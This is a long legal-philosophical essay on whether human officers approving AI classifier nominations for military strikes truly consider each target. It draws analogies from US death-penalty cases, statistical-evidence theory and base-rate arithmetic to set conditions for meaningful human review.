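Heyns accepts the use of computers in life-and-death decisions. He writes that judges can and should use them to inform their rulings, as long as the judges make the value judgments themselves. He thinks a person must, at some point in the process that leads to an attack, consider whether force is really necessary, as far as possible in the particular case, and sign off on it. He doesn't ask for this deliberation before every shot.

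Heyns therefore accepts weapons under "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 introduced this phrase for the human involvement that a weapon should require. Heyns imagines an enemy commander in a building with civilians. The attacker could flatten the building or send in a weapon that finds and attacks only the commander. Heyns thinks the second option could count as meaningful control because a human has picked the target, the space is confined, and the weapon strikes soon after its release. He adds that armies may even have a duty to use weapons under such control if they are available.

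More surprisingly, Heyns also concedes that control could be meaningful even if humans only programmed the weapon and kept the power to override it, provided they had enough time to use that power. This is hard to reconcile with *Thompson*, in which the possibility of a pardon did not make up for an automatic sentence. An override seems similar to a pardon, since it stops a killing that a rule has already set in motion. Heyns could answer that an operator watching the target knows more about the particular case than a programmer does, and has fewer political concerns than a government deciding on a pardon. The strength of that answer depends on how attentive the operator is.

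On a natural reading, Heyns permits software that nominates targets for a human to approve. Anyone who wants to use his comparison to argue against AI-nominated strikes has to show that the human's approval isn't a real decision.

### Discretion, individual reasons and choice

Heyns borrows part of his argument from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote in 2012 that the law of war implicitly requires a deliberate human decision before anyone uses lethal force. On this view, people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot delegate that authority to a machine. The passages later writers take from Asaro concern justice and due process, not capital punishment. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, quotes Asaro's account of due process as a right to question the rules and their application, and to appeal to human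 understanding. A defendant facing death can do this, but an enemy soldier under fire from a human pilot cannot, and Lieblich complains that such arguments do not explain why due process matters in war at all.

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, looked for the missing reason in administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. Lieblich summarized the argument for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in April 2016. Most wars are now between a state and an armed group, often in a place with no effective government to protect the residents. The attacking state decides what happens to those residents, much as an official exercises power over individuals. Officials must consider each case and may not decide in advance how they will use their discretion, partly out of respect for the person affected and partly because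 nobody can foresee every situation well enough to settle it by rule.

On this view, a weapon that runs on a fixed algorithm binds its users' discretion. The programmers' own judgment doesn't fix this, because they used it too early. Lieblich distinguishes bullets, which can't change course either, because they land so soon after the shot that circumstances hardly ever change in between. He is willing to accept that landmines share the fault of autonomous weapons.

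The argument mainly supports protecting civilians, and Lieblich is more tentative about combatants. He concedes that if an army may attack soldiers purely because of their status, it needs no substantive discretion to do so. If the moral reason is that soldiers pose a threat, some discretion must remain, for instance to recognize that a soldier is too badly wounded to fight. But this discretion concerns only whether a soldier is eligible to be attacked, and gives an attacker no reason to consider sparing a healthy one. Lieblich also points to lawyers who argue for a duty to capture soldiers where possible, while admitting that this is perhaps not yet the law.

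Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, distinguishes war from other uses of force more sharply. Outside combat, she argues, human rights law imposes a "duty to individuate" force, so state agents must justify lethal force by the threat a particular person poses at that moment. She cites European Court of Human Rights rulings on shootings along the buffer zone in Cyprus, which required the authorities to assess whether lethal force was absolutely necessary even if the person had ignored a warning, seemed to have a weapon or wore an enemy uniform. Brehm concludes that a sentry gun programmed to shoot every prisoner who tries to escape from a prisoner-of-war camp would be unlawful, even though the camp exists because of a war.

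Brehm finds much more room in combat for status-based targeting, which she calls categorical killing. She still wants humans to keep active and constant control over every attack, so that they can notice changes and adjust. Under her two standards, a police officer needs a reason to shoot this man now, while a soldier in battle needs to know that the man belongs to the enemy force and has not surrendered. Her account therefore best supports the death-penalty comparison where the rules of combat do not apply.

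Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, come closest to the reasoning in *Woodson*. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not require it, so if an army programs a weapon to attack every lawful target it identifies, the permission becomes an instruction. In a shorter essay, they argue that armies usually do less harm than the law allows because people hold back, and that such a weapon would raise the harm to the legal limit.

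Shany and Shereshevsky take an example of restraint from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he let one go who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve the choice itself, even when a soldier spares someone on a whim. They do not rest their argument on compassion, since soldiers can also be cruel. They accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh the value of keeping that choice, and that a weapon able to hold its fire for humane reasons would weaken their argument.

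In *Furman*, the Supreme Court objected to death sentences that depended on whim. Under the later cases, a sentencer must consider the facts about the defendant and respond to them. An enemy who spares a man on a whim has not necessarily considered him. *Programmed to Obey* thus defends less than an individualized determination, and an army could satisfy its requirement by leaving an officer free to say no on a whim.

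### The argument in four steps

These writers mostly had fully autonomous weapons in mind. Applied to software that nominates targets for approval, the argument from the death penalty runs as follows:

1. Killing people by a fixed rule, with nobody weighing the particular case, wrongs them even when they fit the rule.
2. That wrong does not depend on the killing being a punishment.
3. Approving a classifier's nominations amounts to killing by such a rule.
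4. So it wrongs the people killed.

The first premise comes from capital law. Shuman fitted Nevada's rule for a mandatory death sentence exactly, and he was still entitled to a hearing. Better accuracy therefore doesn't answer the argument, because even if the software made no mistakes, the people it flagged could still complain that nobody had considered them as individuals.

The second premise extends the objection to mandatory death sentences beyond criminal sentencing. It has some support in human rights law, which Brehm notes also forbids states to keep migrants in detention under "a mandatory rule for a broad category." Immigration detention is not meant as a punishment, but it is also very different from combat.

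Together, the two premises may seem to imply that too many killings are wrong. A rifleman who uses no software and shoots at anyone in an enemy uniform kills people for fitting a description and knows nothing else about them. If that wrongs them, so does most ordinary fighting. Heyns plainly rejects that conclusion, since he accepts that commanders may target people by status.

The best way to keep the argument from applying to ordinary soldiers is to limit its first premise to mandatory rules, which determine whether someone is killed as well as who may be killed. The law limits whom a rifleman may kill, but he or his commander still decides whether to do it. Defenders of the argument must then show that an officer who approves nominations has less choice than the rifleman. This is not obvious, because an officer at a desk usually has more time than a soldier under fire and may have a file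 to read.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which Shany and Shereshevsky reject. They suggest that an officer who defers to the software probably does so because he thinks it is better at telling who is a lawful target. He can still decide whether to attack. In their view, pressure to agree doesn't remove that choice, just as pressure from comrades doesn't excuse a soldier who commits a crime. They care about the formal ability to refuse, and in their shorter essay they suggest that even a choice too constrained to count as meaningful human control could be enough.

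Capital law offers some evidence that a formal ability to refuse is not enough. In *Woodson*, the Court struck down a mandatory death penalty statute even though jurors could avoid the sentence by acquitting. But those jurors had to break their oaths to show mercy, whereas an officer who rejects a nomination normally breaks no rule. The officer's power to refuse is therefore worth more than the jurors' was, though having it is not the same as considering the person nominated.

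### Three capital counterparts of a nomination

An AI nomination resembles a mandatory death sentence in that someone sets the criteria beforehand, without knowing whom they will cover. The two differ at the decision, because when a classifier gives a man a score of 93, nothing happens unless an officer agrees. If the comparison held there too, improving the software would not help, and the army would have to give the officer a real choice.

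The software's nomination may be more like a prosecutor's decision to seek death. A prosecutor proposes that the state kill a particular person, but the proposal binds nobody. American law gives prosecutors wide discretion over this choice, and the Supreme Court held in *Gregg* that their discretion did not make Georgia's death penalty unconstitutional. *Woodson* would not forbid a prosecutor's policy of seeking death against every eligible defendant, as long as jurors remained free to choose life. By the same reasoning, an army may let software nominate everyone above a threshold, provided that someone then freely decides whether to strike.

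This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because it treats the approving officer as a jury, even though he works for the same army as the people who run the software and hears from nobody on the target's behalf. A closer comparison would be a capital case in which a prosecutor's supervisor signs the papers and the defendant is executed without a trial.

A nomination can also resemble an expert's risk score. In Texas, capital jurors must decide whether the defendant would probably commit further acts of violence. At Thomas Barefoot's trial, two psychiatrists who had never examined him told the jury that he would, and one put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute." The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times out of three. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Court voted six to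 three to allow the testimony anyway, trusting cross-examination and opposing experts to expose its weaknesses.

*Barefoot* is a troubling decision, but it shows that a prediction about a stranger does not make a sentence mandatory, because jurors may disbelieve it. Wisconsin's supreme court took a similar position in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a non-capital case, when it allowed judges to consult a computerized risk score as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Heyns's concession about judges and computers fits this model.

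If a nomination is like expert evidence, the officer needs other evidence to compare it with and some way of testing it. In a strike, nobody cross-examines the software. An officer who sees only a name and a score cannot weigh the score, and can only agree with it or guess. The software also goes further than the psychiatrists, who gave an opinion on one question the jury had to answer, because it proposes the person to be attacked.

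Formally, then, the third premise is false. A nomination is closer to a prosecutor's proposal backed by an expert's score than to a mandatory sentence. The premise can still be true of a particular army if its officers accept nominations so routinely that the threshold determines who dies.

### When routine approval becomes a rule

Administrative lawyers have long had to distinguish a policy from a rule. In *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology*, a British case that Lieblich cites on bound discretion, a ministry refused industrial equipment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and it lost the case. Lord Reid said that an authority with many similar applications may adopt a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided it is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

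By that standard, an army may use a threshold of 90 and approve most of the people above it, as long as its officers remain willing to consider anything that sets one person apart. But a man on a target list doesn't know his score, so he can't make his case to the officers the way British Oxygen could by writing to the ministry. Their willingness to listen means little unless someone looks for the facts he would have raised.

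A high approval rate does not settle whether this has happened. Suppose two officers each receive 100 nominations and approve 95. One reads the files and rejects five men because recent intelligence suggests they have left the armed group. The other rejects five because no aircraft are available. Only the first officer's decisions depend on facts about the people. The army could test the second officer by secretly adding a few files that contain a clear reason to refuse. If he approves those too, he is relying on the threshold instead of judging each case.

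How often officers would fail such a test is uncertain. Lieblich considers people's tendency to rely heavily on computers well documented, but Shany and Shereshevsky say that how much people defer to military AI is an open question. They describe an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn in which members of the public trusted a highly trained human over a highly trained AI, but a less-trained AI over a less-trained human. Familiarity with AI made people more likely to rely on it. Another study found that national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI, rather than human analysts, had analyzed the intelligence. These experiments are evidence against assuming that every approval is automatic, but they provide little evidence about how an officer would act when working through a long list in the middle of a war.

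The officer's orders matter as well as his habits. Suppose they let him reject a nomination only if the strike would kill too many civilians or the target has moved. He can refuse, but neither ground concerns the target as a person. He is in a similar position to the Ohio judge in *Lockett*, who could spare the defendant only for reasons on a short list. If the officer could count any fact about the person as a reason to refuse, an order to approve unless he had such a reason would be closer to the Kansas statute and less objectionable.

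Rubber-stamping is also difficult to use as evidence for the third premise, because critics usually worry that officers accept the software's identification of someone as a fighter without checking it. That is a failure to establish eligibility. Its counterpart in a capital case is a death sentence without a proper trial, which would be unlawful even if *Woodson* had been decided the other way. The closest match to North Carolina's statute is an officer who carefully checks each identification and has orders to approve a strike on every man he confirms as a fighter. The law of war does not require his orders to allow for mercy, so a critic who condemns them must argue that a correctly identified enemy fighter has a claim to more than an accurate finding that he is one.

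## Whether a classifier's score is a judgment about the person

A finding that a man is a fighter should rest on evidence about that man. A classifier scores one named person, but the score is based on whether other people with similar data were fighters. When a man scores 93 because he keeps changing phones and talks to known fighters, the army has learned that men with records like his are often fighters. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such knowledge is about the individual, mostly using examples involving buses and taxis.

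In a hypothetical case, software flags one man, Anton, because of his phone use and contacts, and a drone films another, Marek, firing a rocket from an orchard. Nearly everyone would say that the army has evidence against Marek and only a suspicion about men like Anton. The difference is harder to explain, because film can mislead and suspicions based on phone records are sometimes correct.

### Taxis, lotteries and phone records

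Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagined a Mrs. Smith who broke both legs when a weaving taxi forced her into a parked car. She could not see the taxi's color, but six out of ten taxis on the road that night belonged to Red Cab, one of the town's two taxi companies. There is therefore a 60 percent chance that Red Cab was responsible, and a civil court normally requires only more than 50 percent. Yet most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay. The discomfort remains when the probability is higher. In Thomson's second example, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. Few would convict the first man of murder just because 95 of the 100 pellets were his. Psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments and, according to the philosopher Ross, call it the Wells effect.

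Thomson argues that the evidence lacks the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to her, but the number of red taxis in town explains nothing about the accident. Without such a connection, Thomson says, a jury that reaches the right verdict has only been lucky, and it is unjust to hold someone liable on luck. She adds that people should be surer of this connection when a mistake would be much worse than a failure to act. A mistaken strike kills an innocent person, though holding fire can also lead to deaths.

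On this test, the film of Marek is individualized evidence, because his firing the rocket caused the picture. Whether Anton's data are individualized evidence depends on what explains the pattern in them. If he changes phones because his commander orders it, his being a fighter explains the pattern, and the evidence is individualized even though a computer found the pattern statistically. Thomson allows for this when she says that figures on the racial makeup of a company's workforce can be individualized evidence that it rejected an applicant because of race, since an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. But Anton may change phones because he buys cheap ones that break, and he may talk to fighters because two of them are his cousins. An officer who sees only the score cannot tell which explanation is right.

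Chiao's *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (2023) repeats an objection to Thomson, that a statistic can depend on what the accused did. Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing distinguishes the innocent one. If a prisoner named Jones was one of the 99, the count would have been 98 had he stayed out. Thomson can reply that she wants a fact explained by something that distinguishes the accused from the other candidates, and the count would have fallen by one whichever attacker had stayed out.

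Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. A woman who holds one of a million lottery tickets and hasn't heard the result of the draw doesn't know that she has lost, however likely it is. Another woman, whose odds were one in a thousand, reads the winning numbers in the newspaper. She does know that she has lost, even if the risk of a misprint leaves her the same one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Her belief is sensitive because, if her ticket had won, the paper would probably have printed its number and she would have believed she had won.

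The officer's belief about Marek is sensitive, because if Marek had not fired, the drone would have filmed a man standing in an orchard. The software, however, might have flagged Anton even if he were not a fighter, because he would still have the same cousins and the same cheap phone. Even if it flags only 1 percent of non-fighters overall, it might flag one in three of those in that position.

Enoch and colleagues developed this test, but they argue that courts have little reason to care about knowledge for its own sake. They defend suspicion of statistical evidence by pointing to the effect such evidence has on incentives. If group figures are enough to make someone liable, behaving well does not protect him. The argument applies quite directly to war. If having cousins who are fighters is enough to put Anton on the list, he is no safer for staying out of the fighting, so an army that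 wants men to stay out has a selfish reason to look for evidence of what he has done.

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer denied that there is a sharp line here. On his view, all evidence depends on generalizations. An eyewitness is useful only because people in general can recognize what they see. The analyst who watches the film of Marek relies on a generalization about what a rocket launcher looks like from the air, and such generalizations can fail. In Baghdad in July 2007, an American helicopter crew mistook a Reuters photographer's camera for a grenade launcher and killed him.

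Chiao makes a similar point by comparing two bail hearings. One judge follows a risk score computed from the defendant's age, sex and charge. The other considers his record, lack of a steady job, drug use and manner in court. The second judge also generalizes, about unemployed people and drug users, and nobody has tested whether her generalizations are right. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, goes further and argues that statistics can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. Courts are inconsistent about statistical proof. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that they accept it when people sue over exposure to harmful substances, where it is often impossible to show what caused one person's illness.

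The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson gave a different account in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). He thinks people may use statistics about each other as long as they give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how a person has used his autonomy (the choices that have shaped his life) and do not belittle his ability to choose for himself. Marek chose to fire the rocket, and some of Anton's data also reflect choices, such as whom he phones at night. Other data, such as who his cousins are, do not. So using the score does not in itself fail Eidelson's test, but the officer fails it if he has a report that Anton refused to join the armed group and does not bother to read it.

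Schauer is right that film and phone records both depend on generalizations, so "individualized" cannot mean free of statistics. An officer can still learn from the other accounts that he should find out why Anton's data look as they do, and whether an innocent man in Anton's position would have the same data.

### The same record in two cities

Suppose software screens the 500,000 men in a city and flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the other men. How far an officer can trust a flag depends on how many of the men are fighters.

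| | City with 30,000 fighters | City with 5,000 fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 4,500 |
| Other men flagged | 4,700 | 4,950 |
| Total flagged | 31,700 | 9,450 |
| Share flagged wrongly | 15% | 52% |

The software mistakenly flags about the same number of non-fighters in both cities. They make up over half of the second city's list because it has so few fighters.

A fighter is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a man who is not, so a flag multiplies the odds that a man is a fighter by 90. In the first city, those odds rise from 30 to 470 to 2,700 to 470, a probability of about 85 percent. In the second, they rise from 5 to 495 to 450 to 495, or about 48 percent. Anton could have the same phone records in either city, but whether he is probably a fighter would depend on how common fighters are among the other men there.

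Thomson describes the same mistake. A witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man commit a murder. Only one man in ten million fits that description, and Mullins is one of them. If the world has a billion men, a hundred of them fit, so the description alone makes it only 1 percent likely that Mullins is the killer, even though its rarity may make him seem almost certainly guilty.

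The usual measure of accuracy includes the men the software correctly leaves alone. By that measure, the software classifies 98.5 percent of the men in the first city correctly and 98.9 percent in the second, so it looks slightly better in the city where most of its nominations are wrong. A commander needs the error rate among the men on the list, which seems to be what journalists reported for Lavender, at roughly 10 percent.

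Armies seldom know how many fighters a city has. An army that counted every flagged man in the second city as a fighter would estimate 9,450, nearly twice the true number, and would then overestimate how often a flag is correct. A threshold that worked early in a war can also become unreliable as fighters die, flee or surrender, because the software still flags about as many men who aren't fighters.

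The score can still be about Anton even though its strength depends on the city, because the strength of any evidence depends partly on its surroundings. Thomson accepts that a witness's report of a taxi is worth less in a town where many private cars are disguised as taxis, and she doesn't see this as a problem for her view. Suppose film like that of Marek is 1,000 times as likely to exist for a fighter as for a man who is not one. The film would make Marek 98 percent likely to be a fighter in the first city and 91 percent in the second. The change of city matters less for Marek because the film is much stronger evidence than the flag. In the second city, the flag leaves Anton slightly more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, and the law of war presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

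This difference also makes the choice between tests of evidence important. If Anton really is a fighter and his phone habits come from his fighting, the belief that he is one is sensitive in both cities, even though half of the similar beliefs in the second city are false. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a test called Safety, which concerns how easily a finding could have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, doubt its value for courts. For target lists, Safety has the advantage that it takes into account the other men who have the same flag.

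Film shows that someone fired a rocket, but it may not identify him. If analysts identify Marek by comparing his face with photographs of half a million men, false matches become likely again. And if Marek is a civilian, he regains his protection from attack once he stops fighting, so the film is a good reason to attack him in the orchard but a weaker one to attack him at home the following week.

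### Predictions in capital trials

American courts have let people be put to death on worse evidence than Anton's score. In 1976, Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens objected in *Woodson* to treating defendants as a faceless mass. The same day, they issued the main opinion upholding Texas's death penalty in *Jurek v. Texas*. Texas asks jurors to predict whether a defendant will be violent in the future, and Jerry Jurek argued that nobody can. The justices answered that it is difficult but that judges and parole boards do it constantly, when they set bail, choose sentences and release prisoners.

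The two psychiatrists in *Barefoot* answered the prosecutor's questions about a hypothetical man with Barefoot's history, so they were describing people like him. Their profession estimated its error rate at two in three, which is the same kind of figure as the 52 percent in the second city, but higher. Justice White, writing for the majority that allowed the testimony, observed that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong about dangerousness, "only most of the time." Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought that a death sentence requires more reliable evidence than other cases.

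The Court does forbid some predictors. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law "punishes people for what they do, not who they are." Duane Buck had murdered two people in Texas, and his own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who thought Buck was unlikely to be violent in future. But in his report Quijano listed race among the statistical factors and wrote that being Black increased the probability of violence. The Court ruled for Buck, six to two, because no competent lawyer would have put that evidence before the jury.

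This is a generous description of Texas law, since the jurors had to decide what Buck was going to do. But it sets a limit that better statistics could not remove. By this standard, an army should not raise a man's score for his ethnicity, even if ethnicity predicts membership of the armed group. Leaving ethnicity out of the data might not do much to prevent this, because a man's contacts and neighborhood can reveal it.

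The Court has been far more demanding about statistics that might help a defendant. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. After allowing for 39 other factors, it found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for killing a white person as for killing a Black person. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) the Court assumed the study was sound and still ruled against him by five votes to four. It held that the figures showed at most a risk that race had affected some sentences, and that he had to prove someone had discriminated in his own case. The Court accepted statistical proof of discrimination by employers, as Thomson would, but thought capital juries differ too much from one another for the same reasoning to apply.

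Texas could therefore use predictions based on other offenders against Barefoot, while McCleskey could not challenge his death sentence with a pattern in other juries' decisions. A relative of a man killed in the second city would be in McCleskey's position, because proof that 52 percent of the flagged men were civilians would not show that the army was wrong about the dead man. But for a commander deciding beforehand whether to use the list, the same figure would be a strong reason not to.

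In *Loomis*, the 2016 non-capital case, Wisconsin tried to limit the use of scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending as high, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that a sentence influenced by data about groups was not individualized. He also objected that the tool's maker would not reveal how it weighed the data, and that the tool took his sex into account.

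The state's supreme court rejected all three arguments but required a written warning to judges with every score. The warning must state that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as high-risk too often. It must also state that the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether an offender goes to prison.

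A version of this list belongs on any target file, but a judge who reads the list still doesn't know how much to discount the score. For an officer looking at Anton's file, "this score is based on group data" is much less useful than "about half the men with this score in this city are not fighters."

### An IQ cutoff

An IQ score is the closest thing in capital law to a targeting threshold because it affects eligibility for the death penalty. Before 2002, a defendant's intellectual disability was a mitigating fact for the jury to weigh. *Atkins v. Virginia* replaced that case-by-case weighing with a categorical ban on executing intellectually disabled people. Applying the ban requires criteria for intellectual disability. Alabama's are an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and signs of both before the age of 18.

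Florida treated an IQ score of 70 as a strict cutoff. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, so the state's courts refused to consider his other evidence of disability. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled for him, five votes to four, because Florida treated the score as conclusive when experts would consider other evidence, and because it ignored the score's imprecision. A person who takes an IQ test twice may get different results, so testers report a margin of error. The Court wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number." In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), it applied the same reasoning to a man with a score of 74. With the margin of error, his score ranged from 69 to 79, so the Texas courts had to consider how he coped with ordinary life.

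Neither case settled how judges should treat several scores that all fall slightly above the line. Joseph Smith, who killed Durk Van Dam during a robbery in Alabama in 1997, had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Given the margin of error, the 72 could reflect a true score as low as 69. A federal trial judge called it a close case, considered Smith's school records, his family's testimony and three experts, and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court heard arguments in *Hamm v. Smith* in December 2025. On May 21, 2026, the Court issued a one-sentence order dismissing the case as "improvidently granted," meaning it should not have agreed to hear it.

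Alabama therefore cannot execute Smith, but the Court still has not resolved whether and how states may consider multiple scores (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Because four justices dissented, Fritze (2026) infers in *Divided Supreme Court decision bars Alabama from executing an inmate* that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett joined the three liberals in dismissing the case. In June the Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño. Totenberg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that Texas will probably execute him even though both the state's experts and his own had found him ineligible for execution. Texas had conceded in 2000 that Saldaño's first death sentence was tainted by testimony from Quijano, who had treated his being Hispanic as a sign that he was dangerous.

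The justices in *Hamm* disagreed about what an IQ score is for, which makes their opinions more useful here than the outcome. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the trial judge was right to read the scores together with everything else known about Smith. She quoted *Hall*'s view that a diagnosis reflects clinical judgment, not an actuarial calculation. Justice Alito, in dissent, thought courts should determine a defendant's IQ from his scores and valid statistical methods alone. Alabama had suggested several such methods, including taking the average, median or highest score. The experts disagreed even about the direction of the likely error. Alito cited studies suggesting that a person's higher scores are the better guide, while the main professional association for intellectual disability argued that several scores close to the cutoff can mean the true IQ is lower than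 all of them.

Alito's position has some merit, because details about an individual can help to kill him as well as save him. In *Moore*, the Texas courts had used personal details to resolve the doubt against the prisoner. They reasoned that he had probably been depressed and had made little effort on the test, so his real IQ must be in the upper part of the range. An officer who is free to adjust Anton's score might likewise decide that his steady job as a pharmacist is a cover.

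### A threshold that *Hall* would allow

The rule in *Hall* concerns eligibility, so it suits war better than the rule in *Woodson*. Someone who thinks enemy fighters have no claim to mercy can still accept that an army must not treat a man as a fighter based on a score it has not examined.

*Hall* did not forbid cutoffs. By analogy, an army could keep its threshold of 90 and use it to decide whose files to open. It could not treat Anton's score of 93 as settling whether he is a fighter, or refuse to look at other evidence about him. The rule would protect only people in danger of being killed, so the army would have no duty to investigate men who score 88 to find out whether they are fighters.

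A classifier's margin of error has to be measured differently from an IQ test's. Smith's score varied from one test to the next, but a classifier given the same data will normally return 93 every time, so running it again doesn't show how reliable it is. The data may be wrong, for instance because Anton's brother uses the phone, and the army may not know how likely a man with a 93 is to be a fighter in this city this month. To estimate that likelihood, analysts would have to investigate a random sample of men with similar scores by some other method. If 150 of 200 turned out to be fighters, the best estimate would be 75 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. A sample from another city, or from the first month of the war, could be badly misleading.

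Agreement between systems can also be weak evidence that they are right. The Court warned in *Hall* that a flawed test can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Two programs that both use Anton's phone records may produce the same wrong result about him. Checking against a separate source can help a great deal. Suppose that in the second city analysts check all 9,450 flagged men against informants' reports, which correctly classify nine in ten fighters and nine in ten of the others. The list shrinks to 4,545 men, and the share of mistakes falls from 52 to 11 percent. That result depends on the informants' mistakes being unrelated to the software's. If the informants also suspect anyone with fighters in the family, the mistakes will overlap.

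*Hall* seems to leave room for a very high score to be enough without other evidence, since a court needs no further evidence about a man whose IQ scores are all around 120. A classifier would have to meet a strict standard. The software could flag only about one in 2,000 of the men who aren't fighters in the second city, instead of one in 100, if wrong flags were to fall to 5 percent of the list while it still found 90 percent of the fighters. The army would also have to demonstrate this accuracy on men it had investigated independently.

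The burden of proof differs as well. Hall and Smith had to prove that they were disabled, so an unresolved doubt counted against them. In war, doubt is supposed to count in the person's favor. If an officer looks for other evidence about Anton and finds none, he has only the score, which a Hall-type rule bars him from treating as conclusive, so he should not approve the strike.

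## What a human approver must do for the target to have been considered

An officer can have a good file on a man and still not make the decision himself, because he believes it is really someone else's. American law has dealt with the same problem among jurors.

Bobby Caldwell, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), shot the owner of a small grocery store while robbing it. At sentencing, his lawyers cited his youth, family background and poverty, and told the jurors that his life was in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair and told the jurors that their decision was not final, because the state supreme court would automatically review it. The judge agreed with him in front of the jury. The jurors chose death, and the state supreme court split four to four, which left the sentence in place.

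The U.S. Supreme Court set the sentence aside by five votes to three. Justice Marshall wrote that the Constitution does not allow a death sentence imposed by jurors whom the state has led to believe that the responsibility lies elsewhere. Appeal judges work from a written record, presume that the jury was right and do not grant mercy, so if jurors leave the decision to them, nobody decides whether the defendant should be sentenced to death.

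Marshall also thought that such jurors would lean toward death. A juror who was not convinced might vote for it anyway, to express disapproval of the crime, and trust the judges to correct the mistake. Only death sentences received this review, so a juror could hand the decision to the judges only by voting for death. Relying on the judges is tempting because the choice is uncomfortable, and other jurors could use the promise of review to pressure a reluctant colleague. A defendant might then be executed without anyone having determined that he should be.

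Justice O'Connor, whose vote made the majority, objected to the prosecutor's remarks because they were misleading. She thought a state could give jurors accurate information about what happens after they vote. The Court followed her narrower view in *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994).

An officer who approves targets can misunderstand his role much as Caldwell's jurors did, by expecting a later check to catch his error. Further checks take place only if he approves, so an unsure officer who wants someone else to decide has to say yes. Under NATO's routine, the unit that carries out the attack checks that the man in front of it is the man on the list. It must call off the attack if he turns out to be protected, but it does not normally reconsider whether he belongs on the list, so the officer cannot count on it to catch a false identification. He can also wrongly assume that the analysts or the software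 settled the matter before the file reached him. *Caldwell* would still allow an army to tell him accurately what the other checks cover.

### Four conditions

No court has listed everything a sentencer needs to have considered a defendant. Four conditions follow fairly directly from *Caldwell* and from the duty to consider mitigating evidence in *Lockett* and *Eddings*: access to the underlying facts, time to weigh them, actual freedom to refuse, and acceptance of the decision as one's own. One way to test a condition is to imagine an approver who meets only the other three and ask whether that approver has considered the target. Anton, whom the software flagged because of his phone use and contacts, can be the target in each test.

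Suppose an officer has an hour for Anton, may refuse for any reason and knows that the decision is hers. Her screen shows his name, his score of 93 and the position of his house. She can think about him for the whole hour without learning that the fighters he phones are his cousins. Marshall assumed that the people who choose a sentence have heard the evidence and seen the witnesses. A general who approves dozens of targets cannot do that, and the law does not always demand it of officials. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute about prices at a stockyard, the Supreme Court said that the official who decides must consider the evidence but may let subordinates sift and summarize it. By that standard, a summary gives the officer access to the facts if it includes the main evidence for and against Anton's being a fighter, but a score includes none of that evidence.

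Another officer gets the whole file, with the cousins on page 30, but has only 20 seconds to read it, which is too little time to find that page and weigh it. Neither *Caldwell* nor *Eddings* sets a minimum review time, and the time a person needs depends on the question. An officer watching live film of a man firing a rocket may need only a few seconds, while working out why a man keeps changing phones takes longer. Mississippi had a sensible rule that if jurors could not agree on a punishment within a reasonable period, the judge had to impose life imprisonment. An army could likewise treat a nomination as refused if nobody has had time to read it.

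An officer can lose the freedom to refuse a strike even if no order forbids refusal. He may have the file and time to read it, and regard the decision as his own, while his superiors demand 50 approvals a day or require a written justification for every refusal but none for an approval. Under that pressure, he may approve a strike on Anton, the nominated target, even though he finds the evidence thin. If the only question is whether Anton is a fighter, the officer must be free to refuse because of doubt, but not necessarily out of mercy.

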